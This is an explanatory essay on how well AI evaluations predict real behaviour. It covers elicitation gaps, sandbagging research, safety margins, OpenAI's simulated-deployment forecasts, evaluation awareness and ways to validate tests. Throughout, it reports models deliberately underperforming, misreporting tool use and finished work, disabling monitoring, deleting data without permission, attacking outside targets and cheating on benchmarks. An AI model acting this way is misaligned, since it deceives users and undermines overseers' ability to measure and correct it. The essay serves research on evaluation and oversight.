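The elicitation gap is the performance that the tester failed to bring out of a model, so other people may get more from the model than its score suggests. It is different from a user's own failure to bring out what a model can do, which may leave him with less than the score suggests. The novices in Zhang and colleagues' study, for example, did worse than the models alone.

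Suppose a model scores 40% in a developer's test. A skilled team might reach 70% with the same model, and a novice only 20%. The developer should raise its forecast by 30 points if it is worried about the team and lower it by 20 points if it is worried about the novice. Applying both corrections at once would give a forecast of 50%, which is too low for the team and too high for the novice.

If the developer improved its test and got a score of 60%, the elicitation gap for the skilled team would shrink from 30 points to 10. The novice's shortfall would grow from 20 points to 40, although he used the model no worse than before. A large shortfall among users is therefore not evidence that the tester did a poor job, and may be a sign of good elicitation.

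CSIS lists the user's expertise, along with prompts, tools and time, among the things that affect a model's performance. These can partly replace one another. If an expert publishes good agent software, a novice who downloads it gets some of the benefit of the expert's skill at drawing out the model's abilities, and anyone can pay for more tokens. So a forecast that relies on novices using models badly may go out of date even if novices don't become more skilled.

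### Sandbagging and tests of effort

If a model sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, its score could understate its abilities even with better prompts and larger budgets, particularly if the model can detect that it is being tested. To study this problem, researchers trained models to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password (*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, 2024). Because they knew the abilities were there, they could check whether someone without the password could recover them.

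Further training on a few good examples often recovered the hidden ability, even when the examples covered only part of it. When the researchers had no examples but could judge the model's answers, they often recovered the ability by rewarding good answers, though less reliably.

Training also recovered hidden abilities in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), but the researchers warn that a model locked with an artificial password may be easier to unlock than one that holds back because of its own goals or reasoning. They had only ten test models and one team of investigators, so they could not estimate how often their methods would catch a sandbagging model. Barnett and Thiergart add that testers cannot train a model on examples of something no human knows how to do, such as exploiting an entirely new type of flaw.

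Neuropsychologists have a similar difficulty with patients who do badly on purpose, perhaps to get compensation, or who don't try. They check for this with tests that look hard but that most people with genuine impairments pass. *Performance Validity Test Failure in the Clinical Population* (Roor, Peters and colleagues, 2023) pooled 47 studies of 6,484 patients in ordinary clinical care and found that 16% failed such a test. The figure was 10% in the four studies that excluded patients with an outside incentive to do badly.

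A patient can fail an effort test even when their other scores are valid. Roor and colleagues cite typical figures for these tests, which catch 69% of patients whose performance is invalid and wrongly flag 10% of the others. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are not trying. The test would flag 69 of them and 90 of the other 900, so only 43% of the patients who failed would be people who weren't trying. If 400 of the 1,000 were not trying, that share would be 82%.

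A comparable warning sign in an AI model might be failing easy tasks while solving hard ones, or doing worse than its predecessor on some tasks. METR's guidelines treat low success on easy tasks as a possible sign of poor elicitation. But AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the set, so many of these warnings would probably be false alarms. Evaluators also don't know how common sandbagging is, so they can't work out how likely a model that triggers the warning is to be sandbagging.

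### Can a safety margin cover the gap?

A developer can allow for the elicitation gap by adding safeguards before a model's score reaches the level it considers dangerous. In 2024, METR suggested such a safety margin to cover improvements by the developer before its next round of tests and by outsiders, especially if they steal the weights. An example safety framework from METR (2025), based partly on the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, also calls for "appropriate safety margins".

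It is hard to decide how large the margin should be. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the code requires signatories to use elicitation that matches the abilities of likely misusers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one company's framework for listing elicitation methods without giving evidence that they would match an attacker's efforts.

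No single margin in percentage points would work for every test. Extra computing added almost nothing on HealthBench and about 12 points on FrontierMath, and it made the best models' hacking horizon about seven times as long. A margin that worked for one generation of models may be too small for the next. In 2024, METR's own improvements added 8 points and more tokens had stopped helping, so a tester could have reasonably chosen a small margin. By 2026, that margin would have missed much of what the best models could do at hacking with a larger budget.

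Gains on different tests would be easier to compare if they were measured in a common unit. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* expresses each improvement as the increase in training computation that would have raised performance by the same amount. A developer could then say that its margin covers improvements equivalent to, for example, a fivefold increase in training computation, though it would still need evidence that this margin was large enough.

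Testers can estimate how much a larger computing budget would raise a model's score by measuring how the score rises as they increase the budget. Suppose a model solves 20% of tasks with 5 million tokens and 24% with 10 million. If each further doubling adds another 4 points, it will solve about 36% with 80 million. A developer that thinks attackers could afford 80 million tokens should compare 36% with its threshold, even if it tested the model only up to 10 million. This estimate assumes that the trend continues, so the developer would have to check it with some expensive runs.

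No such curve exists for better tools or methods that nobody has invented yet. METR's guidelines proposed two checks. A second team could try to improve substantially on the first team's result, and testers could later compare their projections with what people actually got out of the model. Competitions like Palisade's could supply the second team cheaply. After enough of these checks, developers would know how large a margin had usually been enough, if they also recorded the attempts that found little or no improvement.

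Even a good record would not rule out a sandbagging model that hid an ability from both teams. Watching for milder abilities may not give early warning either, because the dangerous ones could follow before the next test, as Barnett and Thiergart point out. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability".

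A margin still seems useful against attackers with limited resources, as long as they can reach the model only through the company's service. If someone finds a better way to use the model, the company can test it again and add safeguards. But the company cannot recall copies of a model like gpt-oss once people have downloaded them, or add safeguards to those copies. The margin would therefore have to cover every improvement that outsiders might make for as long as they use the model, including those that become affordable only because computing gets cheaper.

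## OpenAI's simulated deployments: forecasts checked against real use

Developers rarely find out whether a pre-release test was right, because they can't observe most of what attackers do with a released model. But they do see ordinary conversations on their own service, and in 2026 OpenAI used these to check forecasts of how often new ChatGPT models would misbehave. The forecasts concern propensity rather than capability, but they are a rare case of a developer comparing a pre-release test with the released model's behavior.

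### Replaying old conversations

The method comes from Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. It has five steps.

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with an older model. They keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
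4. An AI grader counts each known kind of misbehaviour. If it finds 20 cases in 100,000 replies, the forecast is 20 per 100,000.
5. After release, the same grader counts the same behaviours in the new model's real conversations.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 behaviours, of which eleven involved harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and nine involved misconduct, such as inventing facts or lying about the results of a web search. The researchers made forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect, but fixed those for GPT-5.4 before looking at its real results.

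### How close the forecasts came

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues measure error by dividing the larger of the forecast and observed rates by the smaller. For example, a forecast of 10 and an observed rate of 15 give an error of 1.5. The median error across all the forecasts was also 1.5. The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 results as rates per 100,000 replies.

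| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Claiming to have finished unfinished work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
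| Support for extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The forecast for lying about tools was impressive because the rate had tripled since the previous model. The worst error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. This behavior was 21 times as common as forecast. Williams and colleagues say errors this large limit how much anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

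Twelve of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were too low and seven were too high. All five that were off by more than a factor of two were too low, which is the more worrying error for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

The audit for new misbehaviour has had only one real case to detect, calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues found that their audit would have caught it before release. They found no new misbehaviour in about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4.

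The grader may also make the forecasts look more accurate than they are. It grades both the simulated and the real replies, so if it misses half the lies in each set, the forecast can match the observed rate even though both are too low.

### Comparison with simpler forecasts

OpenAI's usual tests include "challenging prompts", taken from conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. The researchers compared these prompts with the simulation on behaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. The simulation correctly forecast whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, and the challenging prompts did so in 7. These prompts are meant to provoke failures, so it isn't surprising that they predict ordinary use poorly.

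A harder standard is to compare the simulation with a forecast that rates won't change from the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than GPT-5.2's observed rates for 11 of 20 behaviours, and it was not better overall on the test the researchers had planned. It was more accurate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed most, but a developer doesn't know before release which behaviours those will be.

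Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and observed rates on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the rate by the same amount. But some behaviours are about a hundred times as common as others in every model, so any forecast that roughly preserves those differences will correlate well with the observed rates. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 when GPT-5.2's old rates are used as the forecast. The median error is about 1.5 for both.

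The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March, before GPT-5.4's release, but these did not significantly beat either alternative. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts in April, after the release but before seeing the results. The new forecasts clearly beat the challenging prompts, but the advantage shrank to 6 of 9 behaviours after the researchers corrected an error that had made the challenging prompts look worse. They caution against treating this result as confirmation.

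The method therefore seems useful for predicting whether a behaviour will become more or less common, though 9 of the 13 cases behind that finding come from retrospective forecasts. There is little evidence so far that it estimates rates better than last year's figures would.

### Simulating the tools

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 reply again to its own real conversations. The rates should have matched those in real use, so any difference had to come from the simulation. These differences caused most of the largest errors. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the simulation's software differed from ChatGPT's, a problem they have since fixed. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been about 2.5, due to changes in what people asked.

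Simulating tool use is a more lasting problem. A coding agent may run hundreds of commands, and each result depends on files and websites that have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to forecast.

OpenAI's solution is to have a second AI model make up the tools' responses. To check how realistic these are, the researchers show a judge model a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and have it pick the real one. If the judge can't tell them apart, it will pick the simulated one half the time. At first it picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5% after the researchers gave the simulating model the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

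This test used about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. The simulated rates of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4 were close to those in the real tasks. The researchers published forecasts for GPT-5.5 but no rates from its actual use, so the check against real use is weaker for agents than for chat. The original conversation is also less useful when the new model takes a very different approach, which is more likely if it can do things its predecessor couldn't.

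### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, its results won't apply to real use. One advantage of replaying real conversations is that they contain few clues that the model is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's evaluation awareness in three ways.

| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Traditional tests |
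|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, shown the conversation afterwards, calls it a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's written reasoning mentions a test of its alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| The reasoning discusses grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

Formats such as exam-style questions made traditional tests easy to recognise. Many of the false alarms in real use came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

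All of these measures are imperfect, because a model that can identify a test when asked may not have been thinking about that while it worked, and a model that did notice may not have written it down. Anthropic instead measures realism by having a judge compare test transcripts with real ones, much as OpenAI did for its simulated tools.

The results also illustrate the difference between verisimilitude (how closely a test resembles real use) and veridicality (how well its results predict real use). GPT-5.2 judged simulated traffic to be a test no more often than real traffic, but the forecast for calculator hacking was still off by a factor of 21.

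The usual worry is that models behave better when they suspect they are being tested, leading developers to overestimate their safety, as Anthropic warns. Some experiments support this. In results described in the 2025 talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, suppressing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding awareness reduced it.

However, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), also from OpenAI, found that all six models it studied handled warnings and restrictions worse in tests than in similar real tasks. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured changed the results substantially, in one direction if the stated objective was correct and in the other if it was false. For instance, a model that thinks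 it is in a hacking contest might ignore a warning that it would respect at work. Knowing that a model recognises tests therefore isn't enough to tell whether its results are better or worse than its behaviour in real use.

Awareness of being tested can also distort capability scores. A model could deliberately underperform, which would make its score too low. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model recognised which test it was taking and decrypted the answers, which would make its score too high. The test measures how well models find obscure information online.

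### Awareness in the models of late 2026

Newer models more often voice suspicions that they are being tested, even in simulations built from real work. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI had it and the older GPT-5.6 Sol redo 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the tasks and Sol's in 2.8%. The rate was 0.76% in the original work, which a mix of models had done. The judge picked Astra's simulated version as the real one 42.6% of the time, so the simulation was still fairly realistic.

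Astra took 34 seriously misaligned actions in these tasks, such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting data without permission, and Sol took 73. The gap was slightly larger without the tasks in which either model voiced suspicion, so voiced suspicion doesn't explain Astra's better behaviour. Suspicion that Astra didn't voice could still explain it, because OpenAI also found that Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there.

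Awareness was much higher in invented scenarios. Apollo Research, which tested Astra for deception and sabotage, found awareness in 41% of samples at one reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

AISI's results show why that is hard to resolve. It gave Astra difficult hacking tasks in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for example by submitting malicious code to open-source projects. It did so in 2 of 500 runs when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes spotted real flaws in the simulation. The result is much less alarming if Astra attacks only targets that it correctly believes are fake.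 But AISI notes that in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before doing things they weren't allowed to do.

Anthropic measures test awareness partly from a model's internal activity, which can reveal suspicions that the model doesn't write down. Its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the source for these figures, criticises the company for giving little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, readers can't tell how to correct the test results.

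A small outside experiment suggests that the effect can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task designed to tempt it. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut this to 7%. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, and the author calls it very tentative. The added line also hinted at what the test measured, so the result is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's finding that the perceived objective matters most.

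### A version for outsiders

Outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's forecasts because only OpenAI has its users' recent conversations. Sheahan and Carroll tried the method with public data in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (June 2026). They used WildChat, a collection of a million conversations that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024 in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

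The researchers had five newer OpenAI models reply to about 100,000 of the conversations, then compared the results with the models' real rates of misbehavior. The correlation was 0.65, again on a logarithmic scale, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11. Replaying the old chats also revealed GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at roughly its real rate. In the main study, which covered fewer models, the average error was 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's own data. Forecasts made with WildChat were correct about which of two models would misbehave less roughly 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

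An outside tester usually can't see a model's full reasoning, which can reveal whether a false statement was deliberate. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from 3.6 to 4.0, but forecasts of concealed uncertainty became much worse.

WildChat is a poor guide to how agents behave. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. The errors were about 37 times as large on the six behaviours most closely tied to agents' work as on the others. Data from real coding sessions may eventually help. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 sessions, some from a public dataset, and found severe cases of agents evading monitoring in about 2% of them and severe misrepresentation of success in about another 2%.

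Sheahan and Carroll also ranked models from several companies. Eleven of these models had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios, and those scores put them in almost the same order. This may mean that everyday conversations reveal a general tendency that also affects behaviour when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll point out that Petri's overall scores may instead mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as making things up. In that case, the agreement would be little evidence about rare and dangerous behaviour.

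### Rare failures and determined attackers

OpenAI says its method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, that failure would happen about ten times a day.

One way around this is to extrapolate. Williams and colleagues cite *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) among possible ways to estimate such risks. In that paper, Jones, Tong and colleagues start from the probability that each prompt will produce a particular harmful reply. They can calculate very small probabilities from the model's word-by-word predictions, without waiting for the reply to appear. They then look at how the highest probability in a sample rises as the sample grows.

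Jones and colleagues used the results from a set of test prompts to forecast how likely the riskiest prompt in a larger set would be to produce a harmful reply, such as help with dangerous chemical synthesis. They found that such forecasts could work for up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested. As a simplified example of the method, which fits a more careful curve, suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts produces the reply once in a billion attempts, and the riskiest of 1,000 once in ten million. If the highest probability keeps rising a hundredfold with each tenfold increase in prompts, the riskiest of 100,000 would produce the reply once in a thousand attempts.

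Jones and colleagues' method can warn of a failure that nobody has yet observed, whereas OpenAI's simulation has to produce the failure at least once. But they checked their forecasts on larger sets of test prompts, not against a released model's real traffic. They also have to assume that later prompts will be of the same kind as those they sampled.

That assumption fails when an attacker searches for prompts that work. Past conversations can't show how a model will respond to a trick nobody has tried, or what people will do with a new tool. OpenAI's study also left out temporary chats and use through its programming interface, both of which someone trying to hide misuse might prefer.

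Even for requests that do appear in past traffic, a low rate can be misleading, because it combines two things:

rate of harmful replies = share of messages that ask for harm × share of those requests the model fulfils

If one message in 100,000 asks for help making a pathogen and the model helps half the time, the forecast would be 0.5 per 100,000. That is lower than any of the table's rates for GPT-5.4, but anyone who asked would have an even chance of getting help. The rate also doesn't measure how good the help was. To find out what a determined attacker could get from the model, a developer still has to test those requests directly and try hard to make them succeed.

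## Study designs that could show whether an evaluation predicts

OpenAI could check its forecasts about ChatGPT because it could count what the released model did. Nobody has a comparable record for most dangerous capabilities, so researchers have to design studies that produce one. They have proposed several designs and tried parts of some.

A study of this kind needs a precise claim to check. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) adapts a procedure from educational and psychological testing. Researchers state the conclusion they want to draw from a score and list the conditions under which it would follow. They then gather evidence for and against each condition, and narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. For example, researchers can use a model's score on a random sample of questions to estimate how it would do on more questions of the same kind,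 if it hasn't seen them before, but they need further evidence to draw a conclusion about a different task.

Testers can easily overlook that further step. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) gives the example of a model that finds errors testers have inserted into published laboratory protocols. Finding them isn't direct evidence that the model could help someone whose own experiment has failed, although the two skills may overlap.

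### Comparing scores with field results across models

The most direct design correlates models' test scores with their results in the field. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) cites a similar robotics study by Li and colleagues, which found that performance in a simulator correlated with performance on real robots. For hacking, the field result could be the share of networks that each model breaks into when the owners have agreed to the test.

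One version of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour to run. At that rate, the computing to test twenty models for ten hours each on each of ten networks would cost only $36,000. Finding ten owners willing to have their networks attacked and supervising the 2,000 hours of attacks would probably cost far more.

A bigger problem is that there are few models to compare. Suppose ten models give a correlation of 0.5 between test scores and break-ins. To find the uncertainty, we convert the correlation *r* to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

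z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

This gives 0.549. The standard error for *n* models is 1/√(n − 3), or 0.378 for ten. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a range from −0.19 to 1.29, which converts back to correlations from −0.19 to 0.86. The test could therefore be an excellent predictor, or its scores could have a weak negative correlation with the outcome.

| Number of models | 95% interval around a correlation of 0.5 |
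|---|---|
| 10 | −0.19 to 0.86 |
| 20 | 0.07 to 0.77 |
| 50 | 0.26 to 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.34 to 0.63 |

These intervals assume that the models are independent, which they rarely are. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed a leaderboard with 421 entries, but the same model could appear several times with different reasoning settings. Only 96 entries had scores on all twelve benchmarks in the study.

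Zhu's results also show why a high correlation may mean little. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. A single factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks shared, and models' release dates accounted for about half the variation in that factor. A hacking test could therefore correlate with real break-ins just because newer models do better at both. Researchers need to show that adding the test's scores improves a prediction already based on a model's release date and general ability.

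Gevers and Daelemans (2026) ran this kind of check for common sense in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*. They tested 23 models from six families on four popular commonsense benchmarks, revised versions of those benchmarks, and eight other tasks, such as recognising sarcasm or tracking a character's false belief. To see whether the benchmarks improved predictions, they controlled for each model's size and its scores on unrelated tests. They also fitted their predictions to five families at a time and tested them on the sixth, which guards against a pattern that holds only among closely related models.

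The benchmarks consistently improved predictions for only a few of the eight tasks. Fixing faults in the benchmarks, such as ambiguous questions, did not make them better predictors. Fixing the questions in a dangerous capability evaluation might not make it more predictive either.

However, Gevers and Daelemans did not measure real-world results, because the eight tasks were themselves tests, some with only a few dozen questions. Researchers often have to compare one test with another in this way. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which collects the scores of 53 models on 56 benchmarks, points out that few benchmarks, if any, have been validated. Two benchmarks may therefore agree because they share a fault. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) compares scores with people's preferences instead, and finds that people don't always prefer the models that score higher on ARC-AGI's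 abstract puzzles. But people might prefer an answer for its tone, so this is weak evidence of whether the puzzles predict anything more serious.

A good test can seem to predict poorly if the models studied are too similar. If scores correlate at 0.6 with field results across a wide range of models, they account for 36% of the variation in results, and other factors account for 64%. If researchers then study only the leading models, whose scores are half as spread out, the variation due to scores falls by a factor of four, from 36 to 9, while the other 64 stays the same. The scores now account for 9/73 of the variation, or about 12%, and the correlation falls to about 0.35.

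A developer deciding whether to release a new leading model usually compares it with others in the same narrow range of capability. Adding old, weak models to the study would raise the correlation between test scores and real-world performance without making the test better at telling the leading models apart.

### Pairing a safe task with its target

A safe proxy task is useful only if its results predict those on the dangerous target task. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a way to find out which proxies do. They measure uplift as people's performance with AI divided by their performance without it. Researchers would measure this ratio for many pairs of proxy and target tasks, then calculate the correlation between proxy and target ratios across the pairs.

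Researchers would also rate each task on 18 features, such as how much expertise it requires and how easy it is to detect. They could use the ratings to learn how similar two tasks must be before results on one predict results on the other. They would start with pairs in which both tasks are safe enough to run, then extend the findings to dangerous tasks. That extension would remain unchecked, and it could be misleading if dangerous projects differ from safe ones in a way that the 18 features miss.

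In their appendix, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a minimum correlation of 0.25 between a proxy and its target, citing standards in behavioural science. This seems far too low for a decision about safeguards. A proxy with that correlation accounts for about 6% of the variation in uplift on the target and reduces the typical prediction error by only 3%. In their main text, they suggest that a proxy should account for more than 25% of the variation in new data, which requires a correlation of about 0.5. A proxy that just meets this much stricter standard still reduces the typical error by only 13%.

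The minimum correlation a proxy needs depends on the decision it will inform. A proxy with a correlation of 0.25 might help a researcher choose which of twenty tasks to study first, but it would be a poor reason to clear a model.

Their worked example pairs designing a protocol for a harmless protein with planning how to obtain materials that could be misused. They rate the similarity at 0.78 and calculate an 88% chance that the proxy is valid. The numbers in that calculation are assumptions meant to illustrate the method, and better ones can come only from data on real pairs. Under the same assumptions, a proxy with nothing in common with its target would still have a 68% chance of being valid.

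Such data are scarce. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of people using models for harmful tasks, and several don't give the number of participants. Anthropic reported results for the same two models on two of the tasks. Claude Opus 4 had an uplift ratio of 2.5 for planning how to acquire a biological weapon and 1.82 for a task about reconstructing a virus. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had ratios of 1.5 and 1.32. Opus 4 had the higher ratio on both tasks, but even two unrelated tasks would rank two models the same way half the time. The ratios also vary between trials. Anthropic's system card for 3.7 Sonnet had earlier reported 2.1, rather than 1.5, on the acquisition task.

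### Prediction evaluations

A developer that understands its model should be able to predict how it will do on tests nobody has run yet. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, Chan proposes checking this. In his main example, a developer gives a regulator a model and its test results. The regulator builds new tests of the same general kind but with more varied conditions, and describes them to the developer. Without running the model, the developer must predict whether it will succeed at each test. The regulator then runs the tests and counts the correct predictions.

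Poor predictions would suggest that the developer doesn't know how far its results generalise. The regulator could then ask for more tests, require closer monitoring after release or block the release. A developer could also use the method privately to find out how much to trust its own evaluations. This would require little more than a second set of tests and some staff time.

Chan suggests comparing a developer's predictions about a model with those of people who know only basic facts about it, such as its size and how much computing went into training it. This is better than his other suggestion, which is to treat accuracy near 50% on yes-or-no questions as a sign of poor understanding. If the model fails nine tests in ten, a developer could get 90% right by predicting failure every time. The comparison also needs plenty of questions. With 50 questions that are each as likely to turn out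 yes as no, someone who guessed would get at least 30 right about one time in ten.

Developers might also adjust their predictions to suit the regulator. Underestimating a dangerous capability is more harmful than overestimating it, but if the regulator penalised underestimates more heavily, developers would have reason to exaggerate every capability. Chan suggests also judging the reasoning behind the predictions, or looking for developers who consistently overestimate.

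Chan acknowledges that it may be simpler to run the extra tests and look at the results. Asking for predictions first is still worthwhile when the tests can't cover every situation a model will be used in after release, because a developer that is often surprised by new tests will probably be surprised by users too. But since both sets are tests, a developer could become very good at predicting results on one simulated network from results on another without being able to predict what happens on a real one.

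### Forecasts registered in advance

Researchers can avoid that limitation by forecasting a field result. They write down the forecast before anyone knows the outcome, along with the model version, the conditions and the result that would prove them wrong. This prevents them from choosing the benchmark that makes them look best afterwards. That problem made the Hugging Face break-in hard to interpret.

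Forecasts are more informative as probabilities. Researchers can score them by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For example, a forecast of an 80% chance that a model will break into a network within ten hours gets a penalty of 0.04 if the model succeeds and 0.64 if it fails. Always answering 50% gets a penalty of 0.25, so a forecaster should average less than that.

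The same method could measure how useful an evaluation is. Researchers could give a model's test results to a randomly chosen half of the forecasters. If both groups predicted the field outcome equally well, the test would have added nothing to what those forecasters already knew. The forecasters in the Active Site study all knew that models did well on biology questions, so their errors can't show whether that knowledge helped or misled them.

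Forecasts are easy to collect, but a few of them provide very little evidence. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of twenty independent events, and those probabilities are correct, there is still a 12% chance that none of the events will happen. Some forecasts also can't be checked, such as a prediction about what would happen if a company released a model without safeguards, when the company ends up adding them.

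Publishing the plans for a study of dangerous work could help attackers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that government AI institutes keep registered plans in a restricted archive and have independent reviewers check them before any data come in.

### A trial every six months

Most of these designs need data on real outcomes. Righetti, who helped run the Active Site trial, argues in a post for METR that uplift trials should provide this data on a regular schedule, perhaps twice a year. Companies have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so they can't run an eight-week trial before each release. Four new leading models came out while the first trial was running. Under Righetti's plan, developers would keep using cheap benchmarks for each release, and the trials would show how much those benchmarks can be trusted.

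Righetti puts the cost of the first trial at $1.9 million, compared with $2.9 million to develop LAB-Bench and an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test. Benchmarks can be run again on new models, but he notes that leading models outgrow most of them within months. Two trials a year at the original price would cost $3.8 million, a small sum for a group of AI companies to share. He considers a shortage of skilled staff, especially operations staff, a bigger obstacle than money. The first trial also took over a year to prepare and run, so holding one every six months would probably require overlapping teams or much faster preparation.

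Righetti says that adding another model to a trial is straightforward because most of the costs are fixed. That would help a great deal, since a trial with an older and a newer model could show whether the one with higher benchmark scores also helps people more. But each additional group needs participants. If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, as in the first trial, detecting an increase of 15 percentage points would take about 65 people per group for an 80% chance of success. Detecting a mere doubling, to 13.2%, would take about 250, more than three times as many as each group had in 2025. (Both figures are for a statistical test that looks only for improvement.)

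After several trials, researchers could estimate how uplift rises with benchmark scores. Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting uplift from a weighted sum of a model's scores on several benchmarks. Developers would run a new human trial when the prediction crossed a threshold, and would also make occasional checks. An early version of the formula with four benchmarks and only four trial results could normally fit every past result exactly and still be useless for predicting the next model's uplift.

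The trials would be more useful if they recorded why people succeed or fail. Romero-Severson and colleagues think future studies should focus on this more than on statistical significance. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends separate measures of finding information, planning, troubleshooting, carrying out the physical work and recovering from failure, and separate results for users with different levels of expertise. If most novices fail at planning, a model that plans better should help them, and researchers could predict this before the next trial. They would still need to estimate the total effect, because a person who gets past one obstacle may fail at the next.

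Trials also need a rule for interpreting statistically insignificant results. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether an early version of the model Beam helped novices more than the model Kimi K3 did in planning the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Beam's developer acknowledges that the result was not significant and that there was a large outlier, yet concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift". A small, noisy trial can't support that conclusion, because it could easily miss a material effect.

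Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test instead. Before seeing the results, researchers decide how large an effect would matter, and they claim safety only if the data rule out an effect that large. They give a fivefold improvement as an example of such a limit. The Active Site trial would pass by that standard, because the interval for completing all three core tasks ended well below five, but it would fail if the limit were a doubling. The choice of limit is therefore a judgement about acceptable risk.

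Righetti limits his proposal to releases that a company can at least partly reverse. If a trial finds a model more dangerous than expected, the company can strengthen the safeguards on its own service. A few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. He also wants companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows they need them, because good ones take months to build. Harder trials, such as those with teams of experts attempting new designs, will need years of practice with recruitment and methods, so he would start piloting them now.

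### What an alarm or an all-clear is worth

A developer with data from such studies would still have to turn a score into a decision about one model. Suppose 10% of models are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 20% of the safe ones. Of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous, and the test flags 90 of them and misses 10. It also flags 180 of the 900 safe models and clears the other 720. A flagged model then has a one in three chance of being dangerous (90 of 270), while a cleared model has a 98.6% chance of being safe (720 of 730).

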